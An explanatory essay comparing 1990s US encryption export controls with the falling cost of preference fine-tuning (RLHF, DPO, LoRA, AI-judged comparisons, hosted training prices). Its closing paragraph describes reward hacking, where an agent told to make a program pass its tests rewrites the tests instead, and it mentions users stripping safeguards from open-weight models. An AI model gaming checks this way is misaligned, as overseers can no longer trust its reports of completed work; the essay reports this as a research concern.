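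Under the Commerce Department's rules of December 1996, anyone could export a printed listing of an encryption program, but exporting the same listing on a floppy disk required a licence. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published the designs for its key-searching machine only on paper, because putting them on the internet might have been a crime.

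Open-source software made the problem worse. In the mid-1990s businesses began to adopt operating systems and other programs whose source code anyone could read and change. Scattered volunteers wrote many of them, so there was often no manufacturer for officials to bargain with. An American project could obey the rules by leaving encryption out, and programmers abroad could then easily add it. Diffie and Landau say few people who published such code complied with the licensing rules.

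Daniel Bernstein asked the courts to decide whether the government could require a licence to publish code. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a set of instructions in English, or the academic paper explaining the method. It withdrew its claim over the paper after he sued. The docket in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, dates the suit to 21 February 1995. Diffie and Landau date the start of his challenge a year later.

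Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech. In December she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. By then Clinton had moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge its new rules. Patel struck those down too in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

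On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard. The rules also set no deadline for deciding applications referred to the President and allowed no court to review the final decision. The U.S. Department of Commerce quickly warned exporters that the ruling was on hold and the controls still applied.

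On 30 September, two weeks after the White House announced its new policy, the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in a one-paragraph order (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, so no appeals court ruling in Bernstein's favour remains in force. After the January 2000 rules came out, the court sent the case back to Patel, and Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge those rules too. In 2003 she ruled that he lacked standing, meaning that he faced no concrete threat that would entitle him to sue. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), she relied on a government lawyer's assurances that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules.

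His case may still have influenced the reform. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal commentary, accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed likely to strike them down. Government lawyers denied that this explained the earlier move to the Commerce Department. In *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they pointed out that Clinton had announced the move three weeks before Patel's December 1996 ruling, and the dates support them.

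The suspicion is more reasonable for 2000. In its announcement, reprinted in USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000), the Commerce Department acknowledged that the final rules loosened the controls on source code more than officials had promised in September. Between that promise and the final rules, the full court had agreed to hear whether the government could require licenses for source code. But the rule gives another reason for the change, the growth of open-source development, and both reasons could be true.

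### Online commerce and Congress

When few people wanted encryption, companies lost little by leaving it out. The internet changed that within a few years, because shops and banks could not do business online if customers feared their card numbers would be stolen. The administration responded with exemptions, and in September 1998 it allowed exports of strong encryption to protect financial, medical and online-commerce data, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). Many of the customers who most needed strong encryption could then get it legally, and the general limit became harder to justify to everyone else.

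The National Research Council's 1996 report had already concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, that products using DES should be easy to export, and that the government should relax its controls step by step without abolishing them. Many opponents of the controls had expected the panel to side with the administration because it included many former officials. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. The report had no visible effect on policy that year, but it gave critics of the controls a respectable authority to cite.

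Members of Congress began introducing bills in 1996 to limit the administration's power over encryption exports. Later versions were called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. Clinton promised a veto, and none of the bills came close to the votes needed to override it. But in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with authority over it and was headed for a vote of the full House when the administration announced rules with much the same effect. Diffie and Landau read this as a surrender that kept the government in charge. The administration could tighten its own rules without Congress, whose approval it would have needed to change a statute.

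Others in government also had reasons to abandon the limits. Vice President Gore, who was running for President, needed support from Silicon Valley, where the policy was unpopular. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which they could not do if manufacturers left out strong encryption. Diffie and Landau also think that the intelligence agencies had lost enthusiasm for the policy. To win public support, the administration had mainly cited the needs of the police, and its proposals increasingly provided for court-ordered access to individual messages. Such access was of little use to an agency that wanted to collect foreign communications in bulk.

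The police received help with encryption in exchange for the new policy. Nextgov's *White House shifts encryption strategy* (1999) reports that the administration introduced a bill on the same day to help investigators read suspects' encrypted messages. Clinton told Congress that the bill would authorise money for an FBI technical centre to deal with encryption used by criminals (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1999). This may be partly why Reno was willing to support the change.

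### The rules of January 2000

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers after a single technical review. If it heard nothing within 30 days of submitting a complete request, it could start shipping. Products that the rules classed as "retail", meaning widely sold and not tailored to each buyer, could also go to foreign governments. Anyone could post open-source encryption code on the internet without a review if they sent the government the web address or a copy of the code.

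Much of the system remained. Most products still needed the initial review, and companies had to report many of their sales afterwards. They also needed a licence to sell a non-retail product to a foreign government or to provide services designed specifically for governments, such as running a private network for a ministry. The retail category excluded large network equipment, an exclusion Diffie and Landau connect to the fact that national communications systems are the main target of American interception. The bans on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place.

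In October 2000 the administration matched the European reform with a second rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*. The rule removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between private and government customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

In the first months under the new rules, much of the burden shifted from licensing to technical review. In the 2000 fiscal year the Bureau of Export Administration handled 1,094 licence applications, 37% fewer than the year before, and refused nine. It also processed 680 requests for technical review under the new rules. The bureau maintained in its report that the controls still achieved their purpose, because the countries able to make advanced encryption were mostly friendly and a small group of companies supplied much of the world. Officials were judging their own programme, but their claim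 was reasonable for government buyers and network equipment, where they could still stop a sale. The U.S. Department of Commerce was still defending encryption controls on similar grounds in 2007.

Many programs also kept their weak export modes for compatibility long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015, researchers found two serious flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers force modern web connections to use those modes.

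### How much falling cost explains

The falling cost of breaking keys explains why the permitted key length rose during the 1990s and why every increase came too late to satisfy buyers, but not why the government stopped using key length as its main test. If nothing else had changed, customers would still have stopped trusting 40-bit keys and then 56-bit keys, but American companies would have had no foreign rivals to lose sales to. Officials could have kept responding as they did in practice, by raising the limit a little or exempting another industry.

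Now suppose instead that a 40-bit key had remained as hard to break as it was in 1992. Even in 1992, such a key was too weak to protect a company's product plans. Online shops would have wanted more protection, foreign firms would have advertised it, and programmers would have kept publishing PGP. The campaign against the limits would have lost its best demonstrations and might have taken longer, but it would still have had paying customers and allies in Congress.

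Demand from the internet looks like the largest single cause, and Diffie and Landau also put it first. Foreign competitors could meet that demand, so American companies lost sales and had a reason to lobby. The House bill best explains why the administration acted in September 1999. The Bernstein case is a plausible second reason, especially for the treatment of source code. These pressures can't be ranked precisely because the public evidence is mostly dates and statements by participants in the dispute.

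Cheaper computing helped end the limits mainly by closing the gap between the encryption a government could break and the encryption a criminal could break. It did little in those years to make strong encryption more affordable, because any office computer could already run it when the 40-bit limit began. The history therefore gives only indirect evidence about a control that fails because the restricted ability itself becomes cheap.

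## How preference fine-tuning works and why it became cheap

Strong encryption was already cheap when the United States tried to limit it, but preference fine-tuning became cheap only after companies had begun to use it. In 2022 it required a team of paid labellers and engineers who could run several large models together. By late 2026 a customer of a hosted service could train a small open-weight model on 100,000 comparisons for less than $100, not counting the cost of the comparisons. Cheaper computing explains only part of this change, because even the original method used little computing compared with pretraining.

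### The original pipeline

The original method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, and they wrote good answers to many of the roughly 13,000 prompts it used for instruction tuning.

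The contractors then read four to nine replies by the instruction-tuned model to each prompt and ranked them from best to worst. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, for example, one reply might list the steps in order while another digresses into the history of laundry. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs, so this was a quick way to collect comparisons. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

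People cannot rate every reply that a model writes during training, so OpenAI trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and produces a single score, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

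The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. It can't predict them all, because people disagree about what makes a good answer. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data was not used in training.

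In the last stage, the instruction-tuned model writes a reply to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The aim is to maximise this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives reply y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. E is the average over prompts and the model's own replies. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

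The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from. If contractors mostly liked numbered steps, a model trained without a penalty might learn to answer every request in numbered steps, even one for a condolence note.

Even with so little extra training, the full-size InstructGPT gave answers that contractors preferred to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's, though it was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

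Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, instruction tuning took 4.9, and the final reinforcement-learning stage took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. In principle, 27 A100 chips at full speed could have done that last stage in a week. These figures exclude the reward model, the trial runs and the contractors' pay, but they put the total cost, including data and experiments, at a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3.

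Other groups still found the method hard to copy. PPO needed four networks at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a *value function* that estimates how well a reply is likely to score. The model also had to generate new replies throughout training. OpenAI itself used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of the pipeline in the spring of 2023. Most open models that their makers called aligned had received only instruction tuning.

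### Doing without the reward model

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, starts from the same objective as RLHF. For any reward function r, mathematicians already knew what the best possible model looks like:

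π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged it to give the reward:

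r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a formula for people's choices that involves only the best language model and the reference model. DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in place of the best one and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it tries to reduce this *loss*:

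L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The preferred reply is y_w, for "win", and the other is y_l, for "lose". The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. As before, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the clear answer about the wine stain and halves the probability of the rambling one. With β at 0.1, a common setting, σ now gives the right choice a probability of 53.5%, and the loss falls to 0.626. Training adjusts the model most on pairs it still ranks in the wrong order.

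The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code. Training uses just two models, the one being trained and a reference model, and doesn't require generating text. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single questions. Lambert says other researchers didn't find data and settings that worked well until about the autumn of 2023. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then used DPO successfully, and many more groups began post-training research.

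DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. The loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the better and worse replies, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. The model may then give the better reply less often than before. DPO also usually learns from a fixed collection of replies, whereas reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes during training.

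The results of preference fine-tuning also depend on the model it starts from. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on models with under 10 billion parameters. When they applied DPO directly to base models, only the larger ones learned to summarise and follow instructions, and only with plenty of data. Scores in school mathematics improved only modestly. The base models often answered with a single word or phrase, and comparisons alone did not teach them to set out their reasoning in the required format. Using less than a tenth of the data budget for worked examples before DPO raised scores on analytical tests by 15 to 20%.

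### Training a small addition to the weights

DPO removes most of the extra networks but can still require changes to billions of weights. These weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + γBA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. At a *rank* of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the original size, but it can represent only relatively simple changes to W. The constant γ scales this product before it is added to W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

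LoRA saves much less memory and computation than its best-known figure suggests. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can reduce the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by only a factor of three. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines study by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, explains why the saving in computation is smaller still. Full fine-tuning performs three multiplications of similar size for each weight matrix. The first produces the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third calculates how to change the matrix. LoRA makes only the third much smaller, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation that full fine-tuning does.

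Memory matters more in practice because it determines how many chips a person must rent. During full fine-tuning, the computer stores several extra numbers for every weight, often at higher precision than the weight. Thinking Machines says full fine-tuning therefore usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. People who can afford to run an open-weight model can therefore nearly afford to retrain it with LoRA. LoRA also saves memory in DPO, because leaving out the added matrices gives the reference model without a second copy of the weights.

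### Comparisons made by AI

Most of the money in a small project used to go to human labellers. In early 2025, Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* that a human comparison cost about $5 to $20 and an AI one less than a cent. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 per comparison to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they cite a price of $0.67 for human labels from Google Cloud's labelling service. The human prices probably differ because some comparisons require more skill and time. Even at $0.67, human labelling cost about 600 times as much as using GPT-4o.

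A developer gets an AI comparison by giving a capable model the user's question, two replies and an instruction such as "choose the clearer and more polite answer", then recording its choice. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, was the first large-scale use of this idea and used a list of written principles to guide the choices. In Lambert's experience, AI comparisons worked well enough only once models as good as GPT-4 existed. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that these comparisons opened post-training to groups that could not afford human data.

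In late 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, a comparison costs roughly 0.3 cents if the question, replies and instructions total 1,500 tokens and the verdict takes 10. The same comparison costs about 1.6 cents with GPT-6 Astra, so whether it costs "less than a cent" now depends on which model is the judge. The cost rises if the judge writes out its reasons first.

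Developers can sometimes do without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests the idea that the gap in quality between two replies matters more than how good the better one is. The researchers generated replies with two small models, of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and simply labelled the larger model's reply as better. They used these pairs to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its average score was 0.4 points higher than with the original Tülu 3 data, which used replies from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge.

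Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, compare preference tuning with imitation. The Tülu model scored 76.0% on a school mathematics test. Training it to imitate answers from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 70.3%. Training it instead with DPO to prefer those answers over worse ones from a 1-billion-parameter model raised the score to 81.5%. The model improved by learning which of two mediocre answers was better, so a developer does not always need access to a stronger model.

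According to a rule of thumb in Lambert's book, published by Manning, cheap AI comparisons are consistent but biased, while human comparisons are noisy but relatively unbiased. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared preference for long answers does not. Geng and Lambert had this kind of problem when they adapted the small-model recipe for Olmo 3, an open model released in late 2025. During development, the model gave its own name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It also did better on tests for invented facts, even though it seemed to its developers to be inventing more of them. They traced this to a bias towards length.

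Developers use AI comparisons despite these faults, but Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human and AI data in their latest models. A hobbyist may not need to buy any comparisons, since several large collections are free to download.

### Paying by the token

Even with free data and a short loss function, anyone fine-tuning a model had to rent suitable chips, split the model across them and restart the job when a machine failed. Thinking Machines began selling this work as a service called Tinker in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Tinker assigns the hardware automatically, recovers from errors and uses LoRA to reduce costs. LoRA suits this kind of service because one server can hold a single copy of a model and many customers' small additions to it.

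Thinking Machines charges customers for the text they process, at prices published in its *Models & Pricing*. The following table gives the November 2026 price of training on 100 million tokens. Both Kimi models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Price per million tokens | Price for 100 million |
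|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $484 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $3,200 |

The largest model has 350 times as many parameters as the smallest but costs only 73 times as much to train, mainly because it uses a small share of them at a time. Its price is higher partly because Tinker offers it only in a version that accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, and the company charges more for training with long texts. Kimi K2.6, for example, costs $15.40 per million tokens instead of $4.84 in its 128,000-token version.

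A hundred million tokens is a lot of preference data. If a question and one reply together take 500 tokens, each comparison takes 1,000, so the total covers 100,000 comparisons. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities for the same text. Tinker charges the full training price to calculate these through its training interface, which would double the bills to $88 for Qwen3-8B and $6,400 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Going through the data a second time, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, would add $44 or $3,200 if the customer had saved the reference probabilities.

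Human labels for 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 at the lowest price above and between $500,000 and $2 million at Lambert's prices. Labelling them with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost about $310. With AI labels, fine-tuning would cost about $400 in total for the small model and $6,700 for the very large one, plus the cost of generating the replies. On these figures, replacing human labellers saved far more money than DPO or LoRA did, but the two algorithms also reduced the skill and the number of chips a developer needed. Leading companies still spend many millions of dollars on post-training as a whole.

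Hosted prices can also go up. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reports that training Qwen3-8B cost $0.40 per million tokens until Thinking Machines raised the price to $0.44 in July 2026. Huynh, who works for a company that sells cloud computing, calculates that for small models Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as renting chips directly. A customer with the right skills can therefore save money by renting chips and running the training themselves. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide makes this easier by giving simple instructions for reproducing Schulman's results with the company's open-source training library.

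### When the cheap methods match full training

Schulman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. He varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched each time for the best *learning rate* (the size of each adjustment). The two methods learned equally well from small and medium-sized sets of worked examples, but LoRA fell behind when the data contained more information than the added matrices could hold. It also did worse with very large *batches* (the groups of examples that a model processes before each adjustment). Applying it only to the model's attention layers, as the original paper had recommended, worsened its results too.

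In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman attributes this to how little information such training provides. Each attempt at a problem is marked only right or wrong, which provides about one bit. One of his experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters. A judgement that one reply is better than another also provides at most one bit, so the argument plausibly extends to preference fine-tuning, though he did not test that.

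Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an RLHF experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model and used much less memory. *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a method for training models on long reasoning tasks, reports that LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition while using about a third of the memory.

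Many reported gaps between the methods come from careless comparisons. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two small models of 400 million parameters to sort users' requests into safe and unsafe. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates. The lead disappeared on the encoder, a type of model that classifies text, once the team tuned both methods in the same way. They did not repeat this tuning on the other model, a decoder, which is the type that powers chatbots.

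In *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, Fireworks AI, which sells both LoRA and full fine-tuning, taught a 9-billion-parameter model to execute programs in an invented computer language and write out every step. At first, full fine-tuning produced completely correct traces 31 percentage points more often than LoRA. After engineers adjusted the learning rates, LoRA got 475 of 480 traces right and full fine-tuning got 474. LoRA can evidently teach a narrow new skill in addition to a change of style.

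When Fireworks AI trained the model on three unrelated tasks with only the data budget for one, full fine-tuning beat the best version of LoRA by 4.29 points, based on a single run of each. Full fine-tuning took only 8.6% more computing time on the same two chips, which fits Schulman's calculation that LoRA's savings in computation are modest. At the company's hosted rate for LoRA, a run of this size cost $91.79. Older work that Alderete and colleagues review also found that LoRA, at ranks of 16 and 64, trailed full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on code and mathematics, which are broad and demanding subjects.

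The two methods can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. LoRA can introduce new patterns that have little in common with those from pretraining, which the researchers linked to forgetting. A developer who checks only whether the answers about wine stains have become clearer could miss the loss of another ability.

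## Which parts of post-training remain expensive

The companies that build the strongest models spend far more on post-training than they did in 2022 because they keep aiming for abilities that no earlier model had, and reaching those has become more expensive. Repeating a known result has become cheap, and Tinker prices post-training by the token.

### Budgets at the frontier

In early 2025, Lambert estimated in Interconnects what Meta had spent on post-training for three generations of its Llama models. He put the first LLaMA, from early 2023, at far below $1 million because it received only instruction tuning, Llama 2, from later that year, at $10 million to $20 million, and Llama 3.1, from 2024, at more than $50 million. These are an outsider's guesses based mainly on staff and data costs, and computing costs would raise them.

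Human judgement could account for most of the Llama 2 figure. Meta used 1.4 million preference pairs, which would cost $7 million to $28 million at Lambert's price of $5 to $20 each. Llama 3.1 used a similar amount of preference data, so the later increase probably came from larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, even though the Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for it.

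Computing for reinforcement learning has since grown much faster than these budgets. In June 2025, leading companies still spent little on it compared with pretraining, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* by Patel and Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed major gains in ability to larger reinforcement-learning runs.

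In a November lecture, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) presents SemiAnalysis's estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The total includes computing used to answer customers' requests, and the later quarters' figures are projections.

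Total spending has also grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If about half of that quarter's spending went to post-training, it would come to around $5 billion, a hundred times Lambert's minimum for Llama 3.1. The true amount could be well below this, because the SemiAnalysis shares combine two companies. Lambert compares the situation to pretraining in early 2023, when the resources it required were putting it out of reach of most groups.

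Someone who copies a finished model could spend far less than its developer did. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

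A competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

### Changing behaviour and adding ability

Frontier developers spend their budgets on teaching models new skills as well as better behavior. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Skills can cost much more to teach than behavior, because a developer can judge a refusal from one short reply but may have to let a model work for an hour to find out whether it has repaired a program.

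Lambert's lecture includes figures from Microsoft AI on a million practice attempts during one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median length of an attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Using tools | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

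Longer attempts also need more memory, because the model has to keep track of everything it has done so far. Lambert thinks the longest attempts probably run to millions of tokens.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* why reinforcement learning is a slow way to learn. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, because the next word of the text shows how good its guess was. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it gets at most one bit of information, at the end of the whole attempt. If the attempt takes a million tokens, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

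A preference comparison is only about 1,000 tokens long, so by token count, learning from one takes roughly a thousandth as much computing as learning from a long task. A small LoRA file can therefore come from a very expensive training run.

Ord's ratio measures the amount of information, not its value. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than thousands of bits about which word came next in a web page. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's related estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from running a model 100 times longer. Ord took this estimate from two OpenAI charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and better training methods can make the gains much steeper. But Epoch AI agrees with him that more reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks they could not complete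 before, no matter how long they ran.

Figures that Kaplan released on 4 December 2026 show how much this stage can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic did not test all the models under identical settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is hard to dismiss.

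The evidence that behaviour is cheap to change is mostly indirect. InstructGPT's small final stage taught general helpfulness as well as refusals, and users have disabled the safeguards on thousands of open-weight models. Some narrow skills are also cheap to add, such as the invented computer language that Fireworks AI taught its small model. Broad abilities that need long practice, such as working through an unfamiliar codebase, are expensive. A developer who wants a model to behave well throughout such work also has to pay for long practice attempts.

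### Who paid for the base model

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for $400 is using pretraining that another company paid for and gave away. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, also built on an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning to make it better at complete programming jobs.

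Cursor trained the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi model. The score on Cursor's own test of harder programming tasks rose from 52.2% to 63.2%, close to the leading closed models of the time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's computing to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computing as Moonshot did. Cursor avoided the cost of training a base model, but it still used far more computing than a hobbyist's fine-tune would.

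Composer 2 also depended on a strong starting model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. Two more general studies also link the value of reinforcement learning to the model it starts from. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share of an ideal budget and finds that better pretraining makes it worth devoting more of the fine-tuning budget to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to experiments on small models and found that the best share of total training compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

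Those shares are much lower than SemiAnalysis's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, by which post-training takes almost eight times as much computing as pretraining. The largest model in the experiments was tiny by commercial standards, so the best share for post-training may keep rising with model size. Companies can also pretrain a model once and post-train it several times. The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal pretraining loss may be an example.

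Cursor's dependence on Moonshot was partly commercial. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total. A company that only adapts open models has to wait for someone else to release a better one. If releases stopped, fine-tuning would stay cheap, but the models available to fine-tune would fall further behind.

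### Inputs that stay scarce

AI has cut costs most for ordinary preference data. At less than a cent per AI comparison, labeling Llama 2's 1.4 million pairs would cost under $14,000. Lambert wrote in early 2025 that AI could replace people at most stages of post-training with good enough results, but that all the frontier companies still relied on human data for some training and testing. Experts are hardest to replace on questions the AI judge cannot answer itself, because its choice between two replies is then little better than a guess.

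Reinforcement learning for *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using software, requires training *environments*. Each environment provides a task, the tools to do it and a *grader* that scores the result. For its first Composer model, Cursor had to run hundreds of thousands of separate coding environments at once, according to a company post that Willison quotes. Other developers want environments that simulate office work, such as filing reports or editing spreadsheets, and someone has to build each one.

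For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use these environments. A leading concern was *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, and training would then reinforce that behavior. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking and repair. Interviewees also found it hard to maintain quality as the number of people building tasks grew.

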